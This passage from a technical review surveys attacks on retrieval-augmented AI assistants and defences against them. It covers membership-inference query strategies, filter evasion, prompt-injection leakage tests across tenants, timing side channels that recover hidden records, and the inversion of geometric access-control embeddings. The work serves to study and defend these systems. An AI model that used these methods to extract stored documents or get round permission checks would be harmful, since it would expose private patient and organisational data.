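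Gao and colleagues gave the attacker three levels of access. The best-informed attacker sees the model's probabilities and has 1,000 documents from the store, the next sees the probabilities but has only similar texts, and the weakest sees only a yes-or-no answer. The highest figures, an AUC of 0.97 and an accuracy of 94%, come from the best-informed attacker and a single language model, Flan-T5. The weakest attacker, who is the realistic outsider, averaged 69% accuracy across five RAG designs and two collections, medical advice and TREC-COVID, with a range of 61% to 80%, compared with 57% for direct questioning.

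Gao and colleagues also tried the weakest attacker on Dify and MaxKB, two products that companies use to build RAG assistants. They ran their own copies with the medical collection loaded, and the attacker's accuracy was 62% on Dify and 74% on MaxKB. The attacker did worse than on laboratory systems, but these are the only results here from software that companies deploy.

### Exams and entailment

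In *E-MIA*, Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) give the system a 28-question exam on the target document, with fill-in-the-blank, true-or-false and multiple-choice questions that have one or several correct options. The questions focus on facts that a model can't easily guess, such as numbers, dates, exact definitions and technical names. A program marks the answers against a key, so the attacker needs only the text of the answers and some test documents for choosing the pass mark.

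Guan and colleagues tested four open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on the same three public collections as Naseh and colleagues. The AUC was 0.98 or higher in all twelve combinations of model and collection. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the attack identified between 82% and 99.8% of the stored documents. It works because its exam questions are harder to answer correctly by luck. A model has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question about a drug, but almost no chance of guessing the right dose.

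Nguyen and colleagues cut the number of questions to five. Each is broad enough to invite an answer of a sentence or two containing several facts. Another model then checks whether the document entails any sentence of the answer, meaning that the sentence must be true if the document is. This test is stricter than measuring similarity. In one of their examples, a vague remark about a group of chemicals had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to a paper on the subject, although the paper gave it little support.

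The five-question attack reached AUCs of 0.76 to 0.99 on the same three collections and found 31% to 91% of the stored documents at a 1% false-positive rate. It did worst with Gemma 2, the smallest of the four models. Nguyen and colleagues report that it easily beat the 30-question attack, but they limited that attack to five questions too. Five yes-or-no replies allow only a few possible scores, which probably explains why the older attack found none of the stored documents at 1% false positives in most of their tests. The team that developed the older attack had found many stored documents using 30 questions. The fairer conclusion is that the new attack needs far fewer questions, which matters to an attacker when a service limits or charges for queries.

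Some other attacks need control over the system that an outsider seldom has. According to Nguyen and colleagues, one attack switches retrieval on and off, and BudgetLeak changes the maximum answer length.

### How many of the positives are right?

When few of the tested documents are in the store, false alarms outnumber hits, as in the earlier example of 100,000 letters. If 100 of 10,000 tested documents are in the store, an attacker who flags 90% of the stored ones and 5% of the others gets 90 hits and 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of the flagged documents are in the store.

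Lowering the false positive rate to 1% helps, but the same attacker still gets 99 false alarms. Even if the attack detected all 100 stored documents, only about half of the documents it flagged (100 out of 199) would be in the store. The table applies this calculation to the published results. The ranges cover the twelve combinations of collection and language model in each study.

| Attack | Questions per document | Stored documents found at 1% false positives | Share of flagged documents really in the store | Tested by |
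|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of answers (S²MIA) | 1 | 2–28% | 2–22% | Naseh and colleagues |
| Masked words | 1 | 14–80% | 13–45% | Naseh and colleagues |
| Natural questions | 30 | 26–91% | 21–48% | Naseh and colleagues |
| Exam | 28 | 91–99.8% | 48–50% | Guan and colleagues |
| Entailment | 5 | 31–91% | 24–48% | Nguyen and colleagues |

The comparison with an altered copy has no adjustable threshold, so it does not fit in the table. Its accuracy for the weakest attacker was 75% on the medical collection with a standard RAG system. If it were wrong equally often on stored and absent documents, it would flag 75 of the 100 stored documents and 2,475 of the 9,900 absent ones, so about 3% of the flagged documents would be in the store.

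Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate documents are in the store and an attack finds 90 of them. For nine in ten of its positives to be right, it could wrongly flag only ten of the 9,900 absent documents, a false positive rate of about 0.1%. None of these experiments is large enough to demonstrate a rate that low. Guan, Naseh, Nguyen and their colleagues each tested 1,000 absent documents per collection, so 0.1% is one false positive, and the 0.5% at which the exam did so well is five.

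These figures describe someone who tests many documents with little reason to expect that any of them is in the store. Suppose instead that a publisher already thinks it 50% likely that a company copied its book. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a positive result would then be right about 95% of the time (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05)). Membership inference is therefore better for confirming a suspicion about a particular document than for searching through many unlikely ones.

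Error rates on real stores could differ from those on public collections. Guan and colleagues removed duplicates, and Naseh and colleagues also removed stored texts that nearly matched an absent one. A hospital's store is full of near matches, such as successive letters about one patient. Naseh and colleagues found that absent documents scored higher when the store held something very similar, so an outsider could more often mistake an absent letter for a stored one. However, correct answers about a private letter are stronger evidence of retrieval than correct answers about a published abstract, because a language model may have learned the abstract in training but will not have learned one patient's history.

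### Detecting the questions

An operator can screen incoming questions and refuse suspicious ones. This works well against the attacks of 2024. Naseh and colleagues tested Lakera Guard, a commercial filter for attempts to manipulate language models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to detect attempts to probe the store. GPT-4o caught every direct question and 93% of the masked-word requests. Lakera caught only 16% of the direct questions but 97% of the masked-word requests. Neither interfered much with ordinary users.

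Natural questions mostly got past both filters, with GPT-4o flagging 1.2% of them and Lakera 5%. The exam questions passed three open filters 99.7% to 100% of the time, but these filters detect manipulation, not an interest in one document. Someone who read the whole session might well wonder why a user asked 28 quiz questions about the same letter.

Mirabel, a detector published in 2025, ignores the wording and flags a question that is unusually close to a single stored document. This catches natural questions too, because they have to be close to the target to retrieve it. The trouble is that honest users also ask about particular documents. Nguyen and colleagues ran Mirabel on their own attack and on the ordinary questions that come with each collection:

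| Collection | Five-question attack flagged | Ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SCIDOCS | 99% | 88% |
| NFCorpus | 74% | 60% |
| TREC-COVID | 45% | 52% |

In Nguyen and colleagues' test on TREC-COVID, the detector Mirabel stopped honest users more often than it stopped the attacker. Its developers had reported far fewer false alarms on general-knowledge questions, which seldom concern a particular document. Questions to a hospital assistant are more like those in the TREC-COVID test, since doctors often ask about individual patients.

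### Rewriting the questions

Many RAG systems already have a language model reword each question before searching, to correct typos and clear up ambiguity. The rewording can also break up an attacker's request. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the AUC of S²MIA from as high as 0.89 to between 0.51 and 0.61. These results contradict their abstract, which lists rewording among the defences that the attack escapes.

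This protection did not last, because Naseh and colleagues designed their attack for systems that reword questions. They reached the AUCs of 0.93 and above on one such system. The attack still works there because a question about a fact keeps its meaning when it is reworded. Guan and colleagues measured a larger loss for the natural questions, whose accuracy fell from 98% to 80%, but the accuracy of their own exam fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

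Results conflict on how much rewording weakens the altered-copy attack. Gao and colleagues found that it reduced the attack's AUC from 0.75 to 0.56, while Nguyen and colleagues found almost no effect on two collections and a small one on the third. Differences in the rewording probably explain much of this. Nguyen and colleagues had their model keep every technical term, name and number unchanged, whereas Gao and colleagues varied the style more freely. An attack that depends on a few altered words should work less well when the rewording changes those words too.

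Freer rewording also does more harm to legitimate users' questions. Gao and colleagues warn that it may make the system's answers slightly worse, and that operators must weigh this against privacy. The operator also pays for an extra language model run on every question.

### Restricting the answers

The simplest defence is to instruct the model not to discuss or repeat the passages it retrieves, which needs no extra software or computing. Anderson and colleagues found this highly effective against direct questions for some models and collections, but not all. Li and colleagues told the model to summarise in its own words, which reduced S²MIA's AUC to between 0.49 and 0.60.

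Later attacks do not need the model to repeat anything, and similar instructions reduced the AUC of the altered-copy attack only from 0.75 to 0.71. Nguyen and colleagues told the model both to summarise and to reply "I don't know" whenever the retrieved passages were insufficient. The AUC of their five-question attack changed by no more than 0.015 on any of the three collections, and rose slightly on two. Their attack counts a refusal as evidence that the document is not in the store, so an assistant that replies "I don't know" may make the attacker's job easier. Operators want that reply because the alternative is an assistant that makes things up.

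A stronger restriction changes what the model reads. Gao and colleagues converted each retrieved passage into short statements of how one thing relates to another, such as that a patient stopped taking a drug. This reduced their attack's AUC to 0.52, the best result of any defence they tried. The conversion needs another run of a language model for every answer, and it probably loses some detail because it works by discarding the wording that distinguishes the original from the altered copy. An exam on doses and dates might still work, because an assistant for doctors would have to keep those facts to be useful.

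Adding random noise to the answers made the natural questions little better than guessing, but the five-question attack still reached AUCs of 0.84 to 0.92. This defense is related to the differentially private methods discussed later.

Naseh and colleagues argue that any defence against natural questions faces a dilemma. The attack works because the system answers questions about stored documents better than questions about absent ones. To close that gap, the operator must either make the system answer badly about its own documents, which defeats its purpose, or make it answer equally well about documents it does not have, which would make the store unnecessary. The argument is sound for a user entitled to ask about the document, because the service is meant to give that user a correct answer.

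The operator can still limit how many questions one person asks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest watching a whole session for repeated retrieval of the same document, and responding with an identity check, a temporary refusal or vaguer answers. They describe this as a partial solution, and a doctor could ask five questions about one letter without looking suspicious. Testing 10,000 documents would take 300,000 questions at 30 per document, or 50,000 with the five-question attack. Ordinary usage limits would stop a search on that scale, but not a publisher checking for one book.

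The dilemma also disappears when the user has no right to read the document. If the search excludes every document the user is not allowed to read, the target never reaches the model, so the answers cannot depend on it, although search time can still reveal hidden records.

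## Do metadata filters and separate indexes keep users apart?

Filters and separate indexes prevent one user's searches from returning another's documents if every document carries the right permissions and the system checks them before any text reaches the user or the language model. In one published test, a shared store gave users other departments' documents almost every time without such a check and never with one. The time a query takes can still reveal that hidden records exist, and neither control protects against someone who has copied the store.

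A store needs explicit permission checks because similarity has nothing to do with permission. If a finance clerk asks the hospital's assistant about a patient's lithium, the nearest chunk is the discharge letter, whoever is asking. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the requirement as two conditions. A search by user u with query q may return document d only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

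Here θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. An ordinary vector search tests only the first condition.

### Filtering after, before or during the search

The simplest way to add the second condition is post-filtering, which searches the whole store and then discards the results the user may not read. Suppose a cardiologist who may read only cardiology's records asks about lithium and heart rhythm. The system returns three chunks per question. The table lists the eight chunks nearest to her question and compares post-filtering with pre-filtering, which checks permissions before searching.

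| Rank by similarity | Owner | Post-filtering | Pre-filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Psychiatry | discarded | not searched |
| 2 | Psychiatry | discarded | not searched |
| 3 | Cardiology | returned | returned |
| 4 | Psychiatry | not fetched | not searched |
| 5 | Kidney unit | not fetched | not searched |
| 6 | Cardiology | not fetched | returned |
| 7 | Psychiatry | not fetched | not searched |
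| 8 | Cardiology | not fetched | returned |

With post-filtering, she gets one chunk instead of three. Nothing has leaked, but the language model answers without two relevant letters, and she may never find out that they were missing.

The usual remedy is to fetch extra candidates. If a user may read a share s of the store, and those chunks are spread evenly through the ranking, getting k results requires about k/s candidates. Five results require about 10 candidates for someone who may read half the store and 500 for someone who may read 1% of it. The system does not know s in advance, as *Revisiting Filtered ANN Benchmarks* (2026) points out, so it has to guess how many to fetch.

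Arceo and Narsing tested a system that always fetched 25 candidates to return five results. Recall@5 was perfect in a store of 100 chunks but fell to 0.1 at 1,000 chunks, 0.01 at 10,000 and 0.002 at 50,000. Random retrieval would produce the same figures for a user who owns 20 chunks. On average, 25 × 20/N = 500/N of the 25 candidates from a store of N chunks would belong to that user, and dividing by the five wanted gives 100/N. Real users would probably do better, because people tend to ask about subjects their own documents cover.

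Pre-filtering avoids the shortfall. An ordinary database index lists the chunks that the user may read, and the system compares the query with each of them. This finds every permitted match, but the system often can't use the graph or cluster index that makes vector search fast. In a store of 100,000 chunks, a query takes 1,000 comparisons for a user who may read 1% of the chunks and 60,000 for a medical director who may read 60%.

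A system can also filter during the search by considering only permitted chunks as it follows the links of a graph index. This can fail when few chunks pass the filter, because the permitted ones may not be linked to each other (*Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors*, 2025). Some newer indexes reduce the problem. Filtered-DiskANN, for example, starts each search from a vector with the right label.

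*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends checking access before the vector search wherever possible, so that documents the user isn't allowed to read cannot influence the results.

### One index per role or tenant

Cluster-level access control grants permissions on whole groups of vectors instead of on each record. The most common form is a separate index for each role or tenant. A cardiologist's query, for example, goes to the cardiology index, which contains only chunks she may read, so the system doesn't need to filter the results by permission.

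Separate indexes take little extra storage when tenants share no documents, as when two companies use the same hosted service. Inside one organisation they can take far more, because the system must store a document once for every role that may read it. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) found in *HoneyBee* that one index per role took 27 times as much storage as a single shared index. Splitting further, into one index per user or per combination of roles, could raise storage more than fiftyfold while making searches less than twice as fast.

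HoneyBee is a compromise between these designs. It divides the store into overlapping partitions according to the organisation's roles, and copies a vector into more than one partition only where the gain in speed justifies the extra space. The system uses a table to look up which partitions to search for each combination of roles. On real datasets with a range of permission structures, HoneyBee answered queries up to six times faster than post-filtering in the open-source database PostgreSQL, while using 1.4 times the storage.

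Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, group vectors into blocks, each containing vectors that exactly the same roles may read. They then copy some blocks and merge others until they reach the operator's storage limit. In their example of 10,000 vectors and three roles, giving each role its own index requires storing 15,000 vectors in total, while copying only selected blocks requires 12,000.

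Merging indexes saves space but puts vectors that a role isn't allowed to read into an index that the role has to search. The search must then examine more candidates, roughly in proportion to the ratio of all vectors in the index to permitted ones. Han and colleagues limit this extra work by searching the fully permitted indexes first. The results set a distance that any chunk from a mixed index has to beat, and the system searches a mixed index more deeply only if it might contain a closer chunk.

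In their tests on three datasets, this was about 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee when each query came from a single role. A faster way of choosing the blocks kept most of that advantage and cut the planning time for a million vectors from 1–22 minutes to under four seconds. However, Han and colleagues found that one shared index with post-filtering is more efficient than separate indexes for users who are allowed to read most of the store.

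Both teams measured speed, recall and storage, but neither ran an attack. Their designs save storage by putting vectors with different access restrictions in the same index. These shared indexes still rely on a filter to protect data, so they should not be treated as equivalent to fully separate indexes.

### A test with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, measured leakage between three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal departments). Each tenant had 100 documents of about 512 tokens, with some overlap in subject. In the gated configurations, the system checked whether the user could use a store before searching it, then checked each chunk the search returned. The ungated configurations had neither check.

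They also varied whether the user's own software (the client) or the server ran the search and called the language model, which made four configurations. In each one they ran 300 queries that users were entitled to make and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. A probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one chunk that the user was not entitled to see. They also tried 90 prompt injections, which are inputs written to make the system ignore its rules.

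| Run by | Permission check | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Prompt injections that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 100% | 80% |
| Server | No | 98% | 62% |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0% |

The ungated results were almost inevitable, since the probes asked for documents in the store and nothing stopped the search from returning them. Injections worked less often than plain requests. They succeeded only because an ungated search returns the nearest text to any user, and they failed completely with gating because the check does not depend on the wording of the question. This is a great advantage over instructing a language model to keep secrets, since a clever question might get around the instruction.

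Gating also added only about 19 milliseconds to each search, mostly to confirm the user's identity, while the language model took seconds. In a separate test with artificial embeddings that were nearly the same for all tenants, gating more than doubled the share of relevant chunks among the top five, because other tenants' text no longer took up places.

The two gated configurations have the same leakage rate, but running the process on the server is safer. When the client runs it, someone who alters the client can call the ungated search and return to 100% leakage. Running the process on the server prevents this, but added about three seconds per answer in this test.

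The zeros also depend on assumptions that can fail in practice. Arceo and Narsing assume that the login system assigns each user to the right tenant, that every document gets the right owner label when it enters the store, and that the database applies filters correctly. They exclude insiders, a compromised server and timing attacks. Their test therefore shows that a correct check works on a small synthetic collection, but not how often real checks are correct.

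### Where the check runs

Many systems leave access checks to the application, the program between the user and the database, so a programmer must remember to include the filter in every query. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, simulated bugs in such code with 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. Two of 1,000 queries leaked another tenant's documents, compared with none when PostgreSQL applied the filter itself. The 0.2% rate depends on the bugs they chose to simulate, so it is weak evidence of how often real programmers make mistakes. Both designs used PostgreSQL, so the simulation did not test any dedicated vector store.

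*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, reports a much worse figure from a study by Namboothiri, in which fetching passages before checking permissions exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries. Arceo and Narsing also checked chunks after the search, but nothing leaked. The most likely explanation is that the two studies count different things. If the server discards forbidden passages before anything else can read them, the user sees none, but passages that first reach an application, a log or the language model have already left the database's protection.

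Liu, Wang and colleagues also compare fixed rules with systems that infer permissions from the content of a request. ARBITER, which uses a language model to filter by role, made the right decision for 85% of 389 queries. Its F1 score, which balances missed and mistaken blocks, was 0.89, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter, meant to protect confidential projects by interpreting the question, caught only 74% of the cases it should have when users left out the project's name.

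Text can also leak after a search that returned only what the user was allowed to read. Arceo and Narsing point out that an assistant may keep passages from earlier in a conversation without rechecking whether the user is still allowed to read them. An assistant that can use other software may do so with its own access rights, which are often broader than the user's.

### What response times reveal

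When the database applies the filter, a query returns only rows that the user may see, but its running time can still depend on the other rows. Budigi and Sirigiri's description of leakage as "not possible" in this case is therefore true only of the returned rows. Espiritu and Cash (2026) showed in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* how much an attacker can learn from query times under row-level security, PostgreSQL's built-in permission filter.

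PostgreSQL sometimes speeds up a query by finding the matching rows in an index of everyone's data and only then checking which of them the user may see. Because the check takes time, a query that matches a hidden row takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing, although both return an empty result. Earlier researchers had used this difference to test whether a guessed value was present. Espiritu and Cash queried ranges of values and narrowed them step by step, so they could recover values they had not guessed.

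They built a hospital database with a million invented patients and 10,000 clinics, and let each doctor see only one clinic's patients. Acting as one doctor, they recovered 99.99% of the social security numbers in the table in about two and a half hours, using 40 million queries, or about 40 per number. In a further test on 100,000 patients, they matched the numbers to the right postcodes and ages without error. Placing the attacker about 3,000 kilometres from the database reduced the accuracy of a single timing comparison only slightly, and encrypting the disk made no difference.

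The conditions helped the attacker. The whole database fitted in memory, which makes timings steadier, and the doctor could send any query directly to it. Most hospital staff would use an application that allows only certain kinds of query, and Espiritu and Cash did not test whether the attack works through one. An operator might also notice or block 40 million queries, though a search for one person's record would need far fewer. The attack was also less accurate against a simpler permission rule that needed no lookup in a second table. One comparison was then right only 73% of the time on a quiet server, and barely better than guessing on a busy one.

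They tested their attacks only on ordinary columns of numbers and short text, not on vector search. A PostgreSQL vector store keeps metadata such as owners and dates in the same kind of column. A post-filtered vector search also examines hidden records before discarding them, so its timing might reveal something about them, but this is only an inference until somebody measures it. The duration of an approximate search varies for many other reasons, which could hide the difference.

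Espiritu and Cash found another leak in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used text search systems. Both score a document partly by how rare the query's words are in the whole collection, including documents the user may not read. The scores of an attacker's own documents therefore depend on hidden ones. In tests on up to 1,000 Enron emails, the attack recovered every indexed sequence of up to four words, enough to reconstruct long stretches of the hidden emails. The attack requires the ability to add documents and a collection that does not change while it runs.

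This leak does not arise with cosine similarity, which depends only on the query and the stored vector being compared. It could matter in RAG systems that combine vector search with keyword search and show users the scores.

The timing leak can be fixed in simple cases. Espiritu and Cash grouped each clinic's rows together in the index and rewrote the permission rule so that PostgreSQL could go straight to them. The attacker's accuracy then fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Neither change had any effect alone. The fix does not suit complicated rules, and it becomes impractical when a table has many searchable columns. Fully separate indexes for each tenant remove the leak entirely, which is a reason to accept the extra storage when the data is very sensitive. An index that mixes tenants to save space does not remove it.

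The researchers reported the problem to all three projects in January 2026. Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, considered it low priority, and the other two acknowledged the report.

### Permissions lost before the search

A metadata filter can only use the labels stored with each chunk. Suppose the hospital loads a shared drive into its assistant, and only the psychiatric team can open the discharge letter on that drive. The loading software reads the letter with an administrator's account, splits it into chunks and writes each chunk as a new record. Unless the software also copies the letter's permissions onto every chunk, the filter can't enforce the restriction. The *Lifecycle* survey therefore advises keeping a record of each text's origin when software chunks and embeds it.

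The effect of a missing label depends on the system's default. The system that Arceo and Narsing tested refuses access unless a rule explicitly permits it, so an unlabelled chunk would disappear from everyone's results, and staff would probably notice and complain. In a system that allows access by default, the same mistake would expose the letter to everyone, and people would have little reason to report it.

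Wrong labels are harder to detect than missing ones. Bodea and colleagues note that employees may change metadata or tags by mistake, and that people often put personal details into documents without realising that the company will later index them. In many organisations, staff in every department can already open every stored document. Copying those permissions would reproduce the problem, and the assistant would make it worse, because a question can turn up a salary list that nobody would have found by browsing.

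Permissions also change. If a doctor leaves the psychiatric team at noon and the store copies permissions from the drive every night, she can search the team's letters until that night's copy. Budigi and Sirigiri avoid this delay by keeping documents, vectors and permissions in one database, which updates them together. When an application instead updated two tables one immediately after the other, they measured an average gap of 3.5 milliseconds, but an overnight copy would leave a gap of many hours.

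Few researchers have tested these failures. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite one study in which protections for a system combining vector and graph search remained vulnerable when the labels on 5% to 10% of the documents were randomly altered. Xu and colleagues found that only four of 56 papers on defending RAG systems focus mainly on protecting the collection before retrieval, and those four concentrate on where documents came from and whether someone has planted false ones.

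### Readers who bypass the search

Metadata filters and separate indexes protect documents from other users, and from outsiders whose questions pass through the same checks. They also stop membership inference through the system's answers for documents the user has no right to read. Someone entitled to read a document can still ask about it, or copy it out a piece at a time. Only 16 of the 118 papers in Liu, Wang and colleagues' survey consider attacks by an authorised user.

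Metadata filters restrict searches, so they do not stop someone who can read the stored vectors directly. If the records are stolen, their owner and role labels could show the thief which ones are most sensitive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes of a vector store that "whoever reads it reads the corpus", because ordinary similarity search needs readable vectors and inversion can recover text from them. Given the recovery rates reported earlier, this is too strong for long chunks, but it is a sensible assumption when deciding who may administer the store.

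Separate indexes help against theft only when they have separate keys or machines. A thief with the cardiology department's key would then get only cardiology's vectors. If one application key opens every index, which is convenient for the programmer, a thief with that key can get all the vectors. Separate indexes would not have helped in the Qdrant break-in either, because the intruder had administrative control of the whole service.

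Deleted documents can also remain readable to someone who steals the index. Many graph indexes only mark a vector as deleted, because removing it would break links that other searches use. *Ghost Vectors*, a 2026 study by Chakraborttii and colleagues that Liu, Wang and colleagues describe, found that an attacker can invert these vectors until the operator rebuilds the index. The reconstructions reached a ROUGE-L of about 21 out of 100. On clinical notes the score was below 1, though the researchers used a ready-made inversion model that performs poorly on medical text.

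Restricting this kind of reader requires changing the vectors themselves. Geometric access control transforms them with a different secret for each policy, and encryption transforms them with a key that the server does not have.

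## Can permissions be built into the embeddings themselves?

Permissions built into embeddings can control ordinary searches. An organisation can transform each policy's embeddings with a different secret, so that a query prepared under one policy finds only documents stored under the same policy. In the most thorough test of this idea, the share of queries that returned an unauthorised document fell from 100% to zero. The transformation is much less effective at hiding the embeddings. An attacker with a few hundred aligned pairs could undo it, and the company hosting the store could sort the vectors by policy without any pairs.

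Researchers call this geometric access control. It suits an owner who does not trust the company that runs the store. Suppose the hospital keeps its vectors with an outside host. A server inside the hospital holds one secret key for each policy, such as "psychiatry staff only". When the discharge letter arrives, the server embeds each chunk, transforms the embedding with the psychiatry key and sends only the result to the store. When a psychiatrist asks a question, the server checks who she is and transforms her query with the same key. The store runs an ordinary nearest-neighbour search over everyone's vectors and needs no permission labels. The server transforms a cardiologist's query with the cardiology key, so it lands far from the psychiatric letters.

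This takes more computation and storage when people or documents fall under several policies. A medical director with access to ten departments needs ten transformed queries per question. A letter that two departments may read needs either a copy under each key or a policy of its own, so storage can grow in much the same way as with the per-role indexes that Zhong and colleagues set out to shrink.

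### A secret rotation

The simplest secret transformation is a rotation. Applying the same rotation to every vector in a policy leaves their similarities unchanged, so a search within that policy gives the same results as before. If two policies use unrelated rotations, a query from one is about as similar to a document from the other as two random vectors are to each other.

Random directions are often close together in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions they are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages 0 and typically differs from 0 by about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 768 dimensions that is 0.036, and the closest of 100,000 random directions to a given one would score only about 0.16.

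In *Trans-RAG*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate version for organisations, such as hospitals in a joint study, that want to search one another's collections without exposing readable vectors. Each organisation has a secret key, and the software derives every step of the transformation from it. The software shuffles a vector's numbers, adds a little noise, applies a slightly curved function to each number and rotates the result. It does this three times and then rescales the vector to length 1. The noise depends on both the key and the vector, so only someone with the key can calculate it.

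Liu and colleagues tested Trans-RAG with ten simulated organisations, eight encoders and three public collections. Search quality fell by 3.5%, from an average nDCG@10 of 0.455 to 0.439. The transformation added about 70 milliseconds to a query with 768-number embeddings but about six seconds with 8,192 numbers, because the computation grows with the square of the embedding's length. It separated the organisations well, reducing the average cosine similarity between their vectors from 0.506 to 0.009. When the researchers searched one organisation's documents with queries transformed under another's key, nDCG@10 fell from 0.407 to 0.037.

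In these tests, the outsider searches with the wrong key and doesn't try to learn the right one. For an attacker who does try, Liu and colleagues argue only in theory that reversing the transformation would require recovering the secret shuffle, rotation and noise, and so breaking the cryptography that generates them. But an attacker would need only a single matrix that converts stored vectors into roughly the original embeddings, and can estimate one from examples without the key.

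At the strength Liu and colleagues chose, the curved function meant to make this harder changes the largest possible number in a length-1 vector by only 0.3%, and a typical number in a 768-dimensional vector by a few parts in a million. Unless the secret offsets the software adds beforehand are large, the whole transformation is close to a rotation with some noise.

### Adding a marker

A marker added to each embedding can rule out cross-policy matches, which random rotations only make very unlikely. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) describes a design by Thuillier and colleagues that extends every embedding with numbers that depend only on the policy. In the simplest arrangement, each policy has its own extra coordinate. Psychiatric vectors, for example, have a fixed value M in the psychiatric coordinate and zeros in the other policies' coordinates. The server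 marks queries in the same way.

Nouyep and colleagues work out how large M must be. Take a query and a document whose embeddings have length 1 and cosine similarity s. With the marker, each vector's length becomes √(1 + M²). If both are under the same policy, their markers add M² to the product of the two vectors, so the new cosine similarity is

(s + M²) / (1 + M²)

Since s is never below −1, this is at least (M² − 1)/(M² + 1). If the query and document are under different policies, the markers add nothing, because each vector has a zero where the other has M. The new similarity is then s/(1 + M²), which is at most 1/(M² + 1). Giving each policy its own rotation as well would change s in this second case, but it would still lie between −1 and 1. Every permitted document therefore outranks every forbidden one if M² − 1 is greater than 1, that is, if

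M² > 2

At M² = 2, the worst permitted document and the best forbidden one could both score 1/3. At M² = 3, they score 0.50 and 0.25, respectively. The table shows the calculation for the query vector (0.6, 0.8) from the first section.

| Document's embedding | Policy | Similarity without marker | Similarity with M² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | Same as query | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| (1, 0) | Same as query | 0.60 | 0.90 |
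| (−0.6, −0.8), opposite to the query | Same as query | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| (0.6, 0.8), identical to the query | Different | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The condition covers the worst case, in which two texts have opposite vectors. Real encoders rarely produce such pairs, and if no similarity were below zero, M² > 1 would be enough. The proof leaves out noise, whose effect Nouyep and colleagues measured by experiment.

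A marker does not change the order of documents within a policy, because the same formula converts every s into a score. However, it divides the gaps between scores by 1 + M². In the table, the gap between the first two documents shrinks from 0.36 to 0.09. Thuillier and colleagues' published code uses a marker of one billion, which works in a store that ranks by straight-line distance. In a store that uses cosine similarity, it divides gaps by about 10¹⁸, and rounding erases the remaining differences. Nouyep and colleagues found that Recall@10 then fell to 0.02. Users still received only documents they were allowed to read, but hardly any that answered their questions. The marker of 1,000 in Thuillier and colleagues' paper kept recall at 0.98 or above.

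### Attacking the published designs

Nouyep and colleagues attacked Trans-RAG, the marker design, a combination of the two, and distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE) with a separate key for each policy. DCPE scrambles vectors but roughly preserves which ones are near each other. The researchers used the designers' own code for Trans-RAG and the marker design, and IronCore Labs' software for DCPE. They left out T. K. Sharma's rotation-only design, which has no public implementation.

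The experiments used the open encoders MiniLM (384 dimensions), MPNet (768) and GTE-large (1,024). To test isolation, the researchers divided 3,600 documents from MedQuAD, a collection of medical questions and answers, equally among nine policies based on document type, project and region. They measured search quality separately on web passages from MS MARCO and on three other public collections. For the attacks on a single policy, they used 3,500 MedQuAD vectors and 300 queries.

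Without protection, each of the 360 isolation queries returned at least one unauthorised document, and about 86% of all results were unauthorised. That is close to the 89% (eight in nine) that random retrieval would give, so the policies had little to do with subject matter. None of the protected designs returned an unauthorised document in any of the three runs. Their recall of authorised documents was 0.44, up from 0.28 without protection and equal to that of a filter that removed unauthorised documents before the search.

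Nouyep and colleagues considered two attackers, both of whom know the encoder but not the keys. One is the hosting company, which sees every stored vector but has no matching originals. The other is a user authorized under one policy who wants to reach documents under another. This user gets aligned pairs for the target policy by colluding with the host.

The user estimates the transformation by least squares, much as ALGEN does for an unfamiliar encoder. To test the estimate, Nouyep and colleagues compared the top ten search results obtained with the estimated and the true transformation, and counted how many pairs the attacker needed before the two lists agreed on 80% of results. The table gives the range across the three encoders, except for the unprotected vectors, where the figures are for MiniLM. Search agreement is the share of the top ten results that legitimate users keep after the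 transformation.

| Design | Search agreement | Pairs to recover embeddings | Pairs to forge a query | Clustering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 300 | not applicable | 0.00 |
| Trans-RAG | 91–95% | 300–400 | 500–1,800 | 1.00 |
| Marker | 100% | 200–300 | 200–300 | 1.00 |
| DCPE | 96–97% | 300–400 | 500–1,200 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Trans-RAG with marker | 91–95% | 200–400 | 500–1,800 | 1.00 |

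The secrets added little protection. The unprotected vectors are already the original embeddings, so 300 is just the number of examples the fitting method needs when there is nothing to undo, and the protected vectors took about the same number. Differences between 200, 300 and 400 mean little, because the researchers tried pair counts in steps of 100 and used a single sample.

Longer embeddings did not help either. Recovering a rotation in 1,024 dimensions exactly would take about 1,024 pairs, but 300 to 400 were enough to approximate it. This is because embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. In GTE-large, 291 directions accounted for 90% of the variation between texts, and in MiniLM, 159 did. An attacker with examples that cover these directions can predict most of the transformation's effect on any new text.

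Noise limited how accurate the attack could become, but it did not raise the number of pairs needed. With the largest number of pairs, the attacker's results matched the true ones 86% to 93% of the time for Trans-RAG and 90% to 92% for DCPE. The same noise affects legitimate users. Trans-RAG changed 5% to 9% of their top ten results, so an attacker with enough pairs got results not much less accurate than theirs.

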